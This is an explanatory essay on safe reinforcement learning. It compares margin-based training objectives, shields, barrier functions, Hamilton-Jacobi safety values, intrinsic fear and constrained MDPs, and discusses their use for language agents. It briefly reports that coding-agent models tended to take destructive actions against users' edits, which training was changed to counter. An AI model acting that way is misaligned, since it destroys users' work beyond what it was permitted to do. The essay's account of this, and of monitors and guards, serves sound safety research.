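# Training AI systems to keep a distance from catastrophe, compared with checking them afterwards

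## What a margin to catastrophe is, and where it can enter

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train systems that act, such as robots, cars and network controllers, without letting them cause disasters. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score normally measures success at a task, and a system can score very well on average while still occasionally driving into a wall.

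Developers can prevent that in two broad ways. They can make the system's distance from disaster part of what training optimizes. Or they can train it for the task alone and handle safety separately, by testing the finished system, proving things about it, or screening its actions while it runs. Most of the research on both approaches concerns robots and small simulated worlds. Developers now face the same choice with language agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). It is much less clear whether the lessons from that research apply to language agents.

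### A walker beside a drop

Suppose a simulated walker has to cross a grid of cells with a sheer drop along one side. The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (here, the cells the walker can stand in), a set of actions (the directions it can step), a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a numerical reward after each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything about the past that helps to predict what comes next. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is an assumption about how the designer describes the state. It fails, for example, if a robot's state includes its current camera image but not its speed, because what follows the same image can depend on how fast the robot is moving.

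A policy is the rule by which the walker chooses its next action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ and usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards along one walk:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the walker it is 1, so later rewards count in full. The training objective is the quantity that the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this is the expected return, the average of $G$ over all the walks the policy might produce.

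The walker has two routes. One runs beside the drop and takes 8 steps, with a 1% chance of a fall at each. The other stays three cells from the edge and takes 10 steps, with no chance of a fall. Each step adds 1 to the walker's penalty, and a fall adds 10. To keep the sums simple, all the steps on a route count even if the walker falls partway.

| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall | Expected return |
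|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 8 | 7.7% | about −8.8 |
| Inner | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The chance of taking 8 steps without a fall is $0.99^8$, or about 92.3%. The other 7.7%, roughly one walk in thirteen, end in a fall. Falls add about 0.8 to the edge route's average penalty, which is less than the route saves by being two steps shorter. Ordinary training is working correctly when it picks the edge, because with these penalties that route is better on average.

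The obvious fix is to raise the penalty for a fall. In this example, the inner route scores better once the penalty passes about 26, and at a penalty of 100 it scores −10 against −15.7 for the edge route. But the right penalty depends on how likely a fall is, and the designer may not know that. If the chance of a fall were 0.2% a step instead of 1%, a penalty of 100 would leave the edge route ahead again, at −9.6, and the walker would fall on about one walk in sixty. Bista makes the same criticism of a −100 penalty for a collision, which an agent may accept if it expects enough reward in return, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if the agent's value estimates are poor in states it has seldom visited. This problem is a large part of why researchers try to keep what they want an agent to achieve separate from what must not happen.

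### Failure sets and margins

Keeping them apart takes some vocabulary from control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial controllers. The failure set is the set of states that count as catastrophic. The margin function gives every state its signed distance to the failure set, positive outside and negative inside. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns a system that assists racing drivers, puts it in one line:

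$$\mathcal{F} = \{x \mid g(x) < 0\}$$

Here $g$ is the margin function, and $\mathcal{F}$ includes every state where the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. For the walker, $\mathcal{F}$ is everything beyond the edge, and $g$ is the number of cells to the drop, which is one along the edge route and three along the inner route.

Failure can be financial as well as physical. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Balances below that line form the failure set, and the margin is the amount by which the balance exceeds it. They insist on defining failure by outcomes in the world rather than by the model's wording, since a series of innocuous purchases can empty an account.

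A system can have a positive margin and still be certain to fail. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall has a positive margin because it has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Control theorists therefore also define the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The car is already outside it. Much of the mathematics, including the barrier functions that limit how fast a system may use up its margin, exists to deal with the difference between having a positive margin and being in the safe set.

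Here, a margin objective is any training objective that rewards or requires distance from the failure set. The distance can be literal, measured in cells, metres or dollars. It can be probabilistic, as when training caps the expected harm from accidents (a constrained MDP) or optimizes the average over the worst few percent of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). It can also be tolerance to error, as when training seeks the policy that does best in the worst environment from a stated set (a robust MDP), in case the designer's model of the environment is wrong.

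### Language models as policies

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This makes it a policy, where the state is that text and the action is the next token. For agents, a coarser description is more useful. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an entire tool call as one action and the full history of observations and actions as the state. *ProgAgent* (2026) divides actions into tool calls, which may change the environment, and replies to the user. It also drops the assumption that the agent sees the full state, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP. For example, an agent at a command line sees only the output of the commands it has run, not the whole disk.

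The formalism fits well enough, but the rewards are a problem. In both of these set-ups the reward arrives only when the episode ends. *ProgAgent*, for example, uses a program that marks the result right or wrong. Unless someone has written a criterion for near misses, an agent that comes within one keystroke of wiping a database, backs off, and finishes the job gets the same reward as a careful one. An agent with a pass-or-fail reward for the task can therefore have repeated near misses without penalty, whereas the walker is at least penalised for its falls.

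### Where safety can enter

The most direct place to add a margin is the training objective. The designer can add a small penalty for every step the walker takes within two cells of the drop. The edge route has eight such steps and the inner route has none, so any penalty above about 0.15 a step makes the inner route the better one. Alternatively, the designer can require that the walker never come closer than two cells, which rules out the edge route. Either way, training produces a different policy. The closeness penalty also provides feedback sooner, because it applies at every step near the drop on every edge walk, while a penalty for falling applies on only one edge walk in thirteen. The drawback is that each crossing takes two extra steps, including the great majority of crossings on which the walker would not have fallen.

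Safety can also enter through a filter that operates during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* tests this in small grid worlds, one of which has lava the agent can slip into. The researchers computed the filter, or shield, once before training, then compared shields of different strictness with no shield, averaging five runs of each. The shielded agents reached high reward early and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training. This is the edge route again, this time from a real learning algorithm. In the other world, where an adversary hunts the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low, so safety and performance do not always conflict.

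Bista argues that when a filter is used during training, the algorithm must learn from the action the filter let through, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never took place. Even then, the policy may come to rely on the filter and develop no tendency of its own to stay away from catastrophe. One remedy is to add the filter's corrections to the training loss, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions unaided. This makes the filter part of a margin objective.

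A runtime filter intervenes while the system is in use and doesn't change its training. Pandya and colleagues divide it into a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for switching between them. Most guardrails for language models have only the monitor, and the system refuses to act when the monitor flags an action. Refusal is a poor fallback for a system already in motion. If an agent driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed refuses to steer, the refusal can cause the crash. For the walker, a good filter would block any step into the cells beside the drop, and the falls would stop. The underlying policy would keep proposing those steps, and how long the crossing took would depend on the fallback. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a filter can fail at the same time as the planner if both rely on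 the same corrupted camera feed or map.

Training and filtering can overlap. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning on a margin function to train a guard, made up of a monitor and a fallback. This is a full margin objective, but it trains the guard and leaves the agent unchanged. One practical advantage is that the same guard can protect different language models without access to their weights.

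The last place a margin can enter is the post hoc check, a proof, test or evaluation that developers apply after training without changing the policy. The most ambitious version is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might build one for advanced AI. The developer describes the whole deployment, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting, and then argues that those outcomes are improbable enough, first for each part of the system and then for the parts together. The argument can rest on what the system cannot do, on the controls around it, or on evidence that it behaves well. Evidence of good behaviour is the hardest to rely on, because conditions in use may differ from those in the evaluation and the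 inputs that trigger a disaster may be too rare to appear in it.

If the developer tolerates falls on at most 5% of walks, an accurate check of the walker will show a fall rate of 7.7%, and the developer will reject the policy. But the developer will still have no walker that takes the inner route. Getting one requires changing the training or putting a filter in front of the policy. A weak check may not even lead to rejection, because ten trial walks along the edge have about a 45% chance of passing without a fall. A margin objective still needs a check as a second opinion, since its designer may have drawn the edge in the wrong place.

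Real systems combine these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent with safety measures at several points, all aimed partly at preventing the agent from deleting or corrupting a user's data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. During reinforcement learning, it therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. In use, the agent works by default inside a sandbox with no network access and no permission to edit files outside the current workspace, though users can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. Unlike a runtime filter, the sandbox limits what any command can reach without assessing each command individually. OpenAI also prompts the agent to clear up conflicting edits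 with the user before continuing. After training, OpenAI ran a new evaluation of whether the model preserves the user's changes.

The reward in that example is not quite a margin objective, because it depends only on whether the model reverted the edits, regardless of how close it came to doing so.

### What a margin objective needs

Penalizing the walker for getting close to failure worked because the grid world already provided a definition of failure, a way to measure distance from it, and near misses to learn from. How much margin objectives can help elsewhere depends on whether developers can obtain the same three things.

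The failure set for a racing car is a short list, but for a coding agent it is not even clear what kind of list it would be. In OpenAI's example, the instruction "clean the folder" can end in a command that deletes everything in it. That may be just what the user wanted, or it may destroy a month's work, depending on which files they still needed. The lack of a usable definition of failure in an open-ended setting is a problem for every approach, not only for margin objectives. A filter needs a definition of what to block, and Clymer and colleagues make listing the unacceptable outcomes the second of their six steps.

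A margin objective needs a sensible measure of distance from catastrophe, whereas a test can use a yes-or-no result. Cells and bank balances provide a natural measure, but a file system doesn't. Any agent with permission to delete files is one command away from losing them, so the number of steps to failure is one almost everywhere and doesn't distinguish safer states from more dangerous ones. The probability of losing data, or the effort needed to restore it, would be a better measure. But somebody has to estimate these quantities, and the earlier example of the walker's designer showed that an estimate off by a factor of five can matter a great deal.

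Training also depends on whether the system can encounter near misses, in reality or in simulation, without too many actual catastrophes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when nobody knows in advance how the environment behaves, the system may have to take risks to find out which actions are dangerous, and the more cautiously it explores, the more likely it is to miss a faster or even safer route. A shield doesn't remove this difficulty if its makers must first gather the data to build it. Developers usually turn to simulation. Pandya and colleagues trained and tested their guard in simulated driving and shopping, where failures do no real harm, and OpenAI uses a simulated user to produce near misses on demand. But this training may not carry over to real situations, since an agent that has learned to respect a simulated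 user's edits has had no practice with a production database whose backups have stopped working.

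## Mathematical results: objectives based on the closest approach to failure

Suppose a designer has settled on a failure set and a margin function $g$. A racing car then has a margin at every moment of a lap, but a training algorithm needs one score for the whole lap. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the margins up, and that can favour the wrong driver. Take two cars and their distances from the edge of the track, in metres, at five successive moments:

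| Car | Margins | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, −1, 3, 3 | 11 | −1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

Car A has the higher sum even though it left the track. The minimum ranks the cars correctly, because time spent in the middle of the track cannot make up for leaving it. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) observe that researchers had in practice used reinforcement learning only for payoffs that add up over time. Fisac and colleagues consider such payoffs unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

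### The safety value function

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, score each trajectory by the lowest margin it ever reaches. The safety value function is the best such score that any policy can achieve from a given state:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ therefore make up the safe set. The size of $V$ is the closest approach to failure that even the best policy cannot avoid.

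The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later. That observation gives the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a)) \Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Consider a car two cells from a wall, moving at three cells per step. Its brakes can reduce its speed by one cell per step before each move. Full braking brings it to the wall at speed 2, then one cell into the wall at speed 1, and then to a stop. The final state has value −1, and working backwards through the equation gives every earlier state the same value. The car therefore starts with a margin of 2 but a safety value of −1.

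This is the central calculation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to work out which states a system can be kept out of. When the environment can interfere, for example through wind or a slippery floor, control theorists treat the problem as a game in which the controller acts to raise the minimum margin and an imaginary opponent, the disturbance, acts to lower it. Akametalu and colleagues even let the disturbance react instantly to the controller. In the walker example, the opponent needs only one slip to cause failure, so every cell on the edge route is outside the safe set, whether the chance of a slip is 1% or one in a billion.

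### Making the value learnable

Engineers can solve the Bellman equation on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables. Larger problems require a neural network that learns $V$ from samples.

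Reinforcement learning algorithms usually learn a value function by starting from a guess and repeatedly moving it towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This works reliably if the update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most some fixed number below 1. The equation then has exactly one solution, and every starting guess leads to it. The update for ordinary discounted returns is a contraction, but the update for the safety equation is not.

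Akametalu and colleagues show why with an example. If the initial guess is −100 for every state, and every margin is above −100, then the right-hand side is the smaller of $g(s)$ and −100, which is −100 everywhere. The guess is wrong but satisfies the equation, so the update never changes it. Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from $V = g$. A neural network starts from arbitrary values and makes errors during training, so it needs an equation that corrects them.

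Discounting is the usual cure, but the obvious form of it fails here. If the designer multiplies the margin at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, a comfortable margin of 3 in the distant future shrinks towards 0 and becomes the "worst" moment of the trajectory. Akametalu and colleagues solve this by shifting all the margins below zero before discounting them, then shifting the result back. Fisac and colleagues carried the idea into reinforcement learning with the form that later work mostly uses:

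$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a)) \Big\}$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends now and only the present margin counts. The update is a contraction because taking minima and maxima never widens the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then narrows it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the bad guess of −100, a state with margin 3 now gets 0.3 − 90 = −89.7, and further updates keep raising it. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

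Discounting also distorts the answer, and it does so in the dangerous direction. Recall the shopping assistant that must keep its user's balance above the cost of living. Say the balance stands $10 above the line, and the assistant has signed up for something it cannot cancel. In ten steps a bill will arrive and leave the balance $1 below the line for good. The true safety value is −1. The discounted equation gives $10(1-\gamma^{10}) - \gamma^{10}$:

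| $\gamma$ | Discounted value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.16 | safe |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | safe |
| 0.999 | −0.89 | unsafe |

If the consequence were 200 steps away, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.9995 for the sign to be correct. This matters for language agents, whose tasks can run to hundreds of steps and whose mistakes may not show for a long time. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the less each update corrects an error.

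Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, identify this coupling of stability and accuracy as the weakness of the discounted equation. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst margin in that stretch, and only sometimes adds the network's own estimate of what comes after. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the average look-ahead, which is 100 steps at $\lambda = 0.99$. A second parameter keeps the update a contraction, so a designer can improve accuracy without giving up stability. They prove that the result approaches the true value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. However, this value describes the robot's current policy, so a low score may mean only that this policy would fail where a better one would not.

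Other repairs change the equation so that its errors are on the safe side. Hsu and colleagues add a target that the system must reach without failing first. In their equation, an episode that ends before the system reaches the target counts as a failure, so discounting makes the estimate pessimistic. They prove that for any $\gamma$, the system can reach the target safely from every state their equation accepts, a guarantee that the safety-only equation lacks. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that is a contraction and keeps the boundary of the reachable set the same as in the undiscounted theory.

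Chance creates a further problem. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted equation for a system that faces both an adversarial disturbance and ordinary randomness. It takes the worst case over the disturbance but the average over the randomness. Suppose the walker's slip counts as randomness, and a fall has a margin of −1. Even without discounting, the edge route then has a value of about 0.85, because the 92% of walks that keep a margin of 1 outweigh the 8% that end in a fall. The edge route therefore counts as "safe" again. Whether this objective tolerates rare disasters depends on which risks the designer treats as adversarial and which as random.

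An ordinary discounted sum of rewards can sometimes identify the safe set too. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that receives a reward of 1 for every step outside the failure set and nothing else, in episodes that end at failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which the system can survive forever has a value of 100. A state that leads to failure within ten steps, whatever the system does, has a value of at most about 9.6. Any threshold between those values separates the two kinds of state. The proof requires an upper limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take. If it can take 500 steps, a doomed state can have a value of 99.3, and a learned value function would have to be extremely accurate to distinguish it from a safe one. The reward must also be for survival alone, because any task reward would make the two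 kinds of state harder to separate.

All of these methods need data from near the failure set. The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* notes that good estimates require many samples, which is awkward for a system that must stay safe while it learns and has only a limited number of attempts.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

The safety value separates recoverable states from doomed ones, but it would let a car race up to the last recoverable point and only then brake. A barrier function $h$ also limits the approach. In continuous time the condition is

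$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simpler rule, under which the margin may never shrink, would also be safe but would get in the way of the task.

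For a system that moves in steps, the condition becomes

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge \rho\, h(s), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

Let $h$ be the walker's distance from the drop, measured in cells, and let $\rho = 0.5$, so each step must keep at least half the current distance. At three cells, the next distance must be at least 1.5, so the walker may move to 2. From 2 it may move to 1. From 1 it cannot move closer, because the next distance must be at least 0.5 and distances are whole numbers. A $\rho$ near 1 makes the approach very gradual. With $\rho = 0$, the condition forbids only stepping over the edge.

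This rule keeps the walker from stepping off, but it allows the entire edge route, where the walker slips on one step in a hundred. The proof that a barrier works covers only the motion that $f$ describes, and here $f$ contains no slips. The designer can allow for slips by setting $h$ to the number of cells minus one, which stops the walker two cells from the drop. But the designer must first know that slips happen and how far they move the walker.

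A barrier function is valid only if, at every state where $h \ge 0$, some available action satisfies the condition. Distance alone often fails this test. For the car two cells from the wall at speed 3, the condition with $\rho = 0.5$ requires a distance of at least 1 after the next step, but full braking leaves 0, so no action satisfies it. The safety value function passes because, by its Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is never greater than the value of the best next state, so there is always an action that does not lower $V$. Researchers therefore often compute $V$ first and then use it as the barrier. With a valid barrier, they can guarantee safety indefinitely by checking only one step ahead at run time.

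### The smallest safe correction

A barrier also shows how to repair an unsafe action. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, a method for training robots with barriers, take a system that directly chooses its velocity $v$. The rate of change of $h$ is then $\nabla h \cdot v$, where the gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. Write $a = \nabla h$ and $b = -\alpha h$. The filter should find the velocity closest to the policy's proposal $v_{\text{pol}}$ that satisfies the barrier condition:

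$$\min_v \; \tfrac12 \lVert v - v_{\text{pol}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \cdot v \ge b$$

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the answer lies on the line $a \cdot v = b$, and the shortest way to a line is perpendicular to it, which here means along $a$. So $v = v_{\text{pol}} + \mu a$ for some number $\mu$. Putting this into $a \cdot v = b$ gives $\mu = (b - a \cdot v_{\text{pol}})/\lVert a \rVert^2$, and therefore

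$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{pol}} + \frac{b - a \cdot v_{\text{pol}}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a$$

For example, if a robot is 2 metres from a wall and $\alpha = 1$, the barrier limits its approach speed to 2 metres a second. If its policy proposes approaching at 3 metres a second while moving sideways at 1, the formula reduces the approach speed to 2 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

The formula needs little enough computation to run at every training step in thousands of parallel simulations, but it assumes that the action affects $\dot h$ linearly and ignores the motors' limits. Simulators advance in small time steps, so Yang and colleagues prove a bound for that case. With time step $\Delta t$, the continuous condition behaves like the stepwise one with $\rho = 1 - \alpha \Delta t$, apart from an error that vanishes as $\Delta t$ shrinks to zero. Because of this error, the margin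 can fall slightly below zero.

The derivation also requires a notion of distance between actions, which velocities have but shell commands lack. For a robot driving towards a wall, the nearest safe action may be to drive a third more slowly. A command that deletes a directory has no slightly milder version, and a command that differs from it by one character may be worse. A filter for a language agent can check a barrier condition if someone supplies $h$, but it needs another way to find a replacement action. The guard that Pandya and colleagues train uses a learned fallback to do this.

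### Barriers as training losses

A filter alone leaves the policy unchanged, so Yang and colleagues also put the barrier into the reward. They add two terms:

$$r_{\text{barrier}} = \min(a \cdot v_{\text{pol}} - b,\, 0) + \left( e^{-\lVert v_{\text{pol}} - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 / \sigma^2} - 1 \right)$$

The minimum penalizes a proposal in proportion to how badly it violates the barrier condition. The bracket penalizes the size of the filter's correction and never exceeds 1, so it can't swamp the task reward. For the robot approaching the wall, the violation and the correction are both 1, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the penalties are 1 and about 0.98. Both terms penalize the policy for driving too fast while the robot is still 2 metres from the wall, well before any collision. A penalty based only on closeness would be the same for a slow approach and a fast one at that distance. The filter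 also corrects the actions during training, and the aim is a policy that no longer needs the filter, which the robot experiments later test.

These penalties weaken the guarantee because a policy will incur them if the task reward is high enough, as with the walker's penalty for a fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward penalties used alone are sensitive to their weights and may be insufficient where safety is critical, which is partly why they argue for combining them with a filter.

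A logarithmic barrier has a price that rises without limit. Interior-point policy optimization, a training method that borrows the idea from classical constrained optimization, maximizes

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{k} \log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected accumulated cost, $d$ the limit on that cost, and $k$ a constant that sets how sharp the barrier is. With a limit of 1 and $k = 20$, the extra term is about −0.03 at a cost of 0.5 and −0.23 at a cost of 0.99, and it falls to minus infinity as the cost reaches 1. In exact mathematics no finite reward could tempt the policy across. Real training takes steps of finite size and estimates $J_C$ from samples, so it can jump over the limit, where the logarithm has no value at all. The policy must also start within the limit. And because $J_C$ is an average, the barrier keeps the average cost below $d$ and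 makes no promise about any single run.

### A margin learned from accidents

In the objectives described so far, the designer sets the margin. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to learn one from the system's own catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues had noticed that deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the future reward of each action, kept repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. They compare this to a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember not to. The networks train on a store of past experience, and as the policy improves, catastrophes make up a vanishing share of that store. The network then forgets them and returns to the behavior that caused them.

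Their remedy is a second network, the fear model $F$. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k_r$ states into a permanent "danger" store and the earlier ones into a "safe" store. The number $k_r$ is the fear radius. The fear model learns to tell the stores apart, drawing half its examples from each, so it keeps seeing danger states however rare accidents become. Its output, a probability between 0 and 1, then lowers the target for the Q-network:

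$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues found that if the fear radius is too small, the model flags only states from which catastrophe is already inevitable, and the penalty doesn't seem to help. The car near the wall needs the warning while braking can still work. If the radius is too large, safe states are labeled dangerous just because an accident happened some time later. The labels also depend on the policy that caused the accidents, whereas $V$ depends on what the best policy could do. A state from which a poor early policy crashed may be safe for a better one.

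Their main theorem shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, then training with an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the reduction is at most 0.02 per step. A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. Both theorems are about task performance, and neither limits how often catastrophes occur.

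The assumption about the danger zone is also hard to satisfy. Lipton and colleagues point out that if every state could lead directly to every other, all states would be danger states. They think physical environments avoid this problem, because a parked car cannot be underwater one second later. An agent with permission to delete files is closer to the problem case. Almost every state it visits is in the danger zone, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees very little.

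### What happens when the barrier is learned

The barrier guarantee holds if the barrier is valid, the dynamics are known and the values are exact. With learning, any of these conditions may fail, and ordinary measures of training success may not show it. Tan and colleagues trained Q-networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, then measured how often the learned value satisfied the barrier conditions. Their plain network kept the pole up for 493 of 500 steps on average, yet its barrier was valid at only about 48% of sampled states. Restricting the output to the range that the theory allows raised this to 75%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and failures that take at most ten steps, their theorem allows errors of up to about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the error must stay within that limit at every state, including states that a good policy never visits.

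A learned filter also changes which states the system visits, and can lead it to states missing from the training data, where the learned barrier function $h$ is unreliable. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train $h$ on a fixed set of safe and unsafe recordings. Their training loss pushes $h$ above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones, and rewards values that satisfy the barrier condition along the safe recordings. They add a term that lowers $h$ at the states that untried actions would lead to, so that the filter steers the system back towards states the recordings cover. This is a sensible precaution, but filters learned this way still lack the proofs available for a barrier derived from known equations.

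For many tasks, nobody can write down a margin. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A person can easily label a camera image "spilled" or "not spilled", but would struggle to say how close the bag is to spilling. The usual approach is to train a classifier on these labels and use its score as the margin.

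A classifier isn't necessarily trained to measure distance from failure. It can meet its training objective by scoring every safe image near +1 and every failure near −1. If the walker's margin came from such a classifier, the cells at distances 3, 2 and 1 would all score +1, and every step towards the drop except the last would satisfy $h(s') \ge 0.5\,h(s)$. Because the sign is still correct, an exact filter could prevent the fall, but only by intervening at the last step. The score is less useful for training than for filtering, because it changes only at the drop and a policy gains nothing by staying further away.

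Nakamura and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the safety value can become. Let $L_g$ be the greatest slope of the margin, $L_V$ that of the discounted value, and $L_f$ the greatest factor by which one step can push two nearby states apart. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_g \cdot \max\left\{ 1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f} \right\}$$

A margin that changes gradually between states therefore gives a value that does too. They conclude that smooth barriers require smooth margins. This goes slightly further than an upper bound can prove, because the bound doesn't rule out a gradually changing value from a margin that changes sharply. Their numerical solution for a simulated car does show the flat, saturated values they describe. The condition is also very strict. With the $\gamma = 0.995$ they use in training, nearby states may separate by no more than about 0.5% per step. They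 acknowledge that this may not hold in the learned representations their robot uses, or when objects make contact.

The repair they propose, called LatentCBF, keeps the same yes-or-no labels and changes the loss. One term pushes the scores of safe examples above those of failures. Another keeps the sign correct. The new element is a gradient penalty,

$$\big(\lVert \nabla g(\hat z) \rVert - \beta\big)^2$$

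which the training algorithm applies at points $\hat z$ on straight lines between safe and failed examples, in the network's internal representation of the images. It pushes the slope towards a small constant $\beta$ all the way along, which turns the cliff into a ramp.

In the car simulation, the penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy in telling safe from failed states. Without a filter, the car avoided collisions in 41% of 100 runs. Barrier filters raised this to 97% with the steep margin and 100% with the smooth one. Nakamura and colleagues report that, compared with a filter that switches to a safe policy, the barrier filter reduced the average size of an intervention by 45% with the smooth margin and 13% with the steep one. The gap between these percentages may overstate the benefit of the smooth margin, because the reductions were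 measured from different baselines. The average intervention sizes for the two barrier filters were 1.1 and 1.3, with wide variation between interventions.

The results on the real robot are clearer. Each method had 60 attempts at lifting the bag:

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to a safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
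| Barrier, steep margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters stopped the spills, but only the one with the smooth margin let the robot complete the task safely in most of the attempts where it would otherwise have spilled. The improvement also depended on the training data. A value function that learns only from a cautious policy predicts poorly what happens when the robot tries to do its task, so Nakamura and colleagues drew half the training trajectories from the task policy. In a separate test where the robot had to follow an unsafe lifting motion, the version trained without this mixture behaved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

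The paper claims no formal guarantee for the finished system, because the representation, the dynamics and the value function are all learned. Also, a point halfway between a safe image and a spill in the network's representation need not be halfway to a spill in the world. The gradient penalty makes the score change gradually, which was enough to guide this robot to a better grasp, but nobody measured how near each image was to failure. A developer who labels an agent's transcripts "safe" or "unsafe" would start with the same kind of data.

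## Mathematical results: cost limits and tail risk

A worst-case objective rules out the walker's edge route however unlikely a slip is. This standard is often too strict, because almost anything useful carries some chance of harm. A designer may prefer to state how much risk is acceptable, either by limiting the expected amount of harm or by training the system to improve the worst few percent of outcomes instead of the average.

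### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP keeps reward and harm in separate accounts:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

As before, $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected accumulated cost and $d$ the limit. The designer no longer has to decide how many steps a fall is worth. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains results from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these problems, argues that most real problems are easiest to state this way, with several objectives.

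Let the walker lose 1 per step, let a fall cost 1 in the separate account, and let the limit be falls on 5% of walks. The edge route returns −8 but breaks the limit, with falls on 7.7% of walks. The inner route returns −10 and uses none of the allowance. The best policy is a mixture. The walker flips a weighted coin before setting out and takes the edge with probability $p$, where

$$0.0773\,p \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 0.647$$

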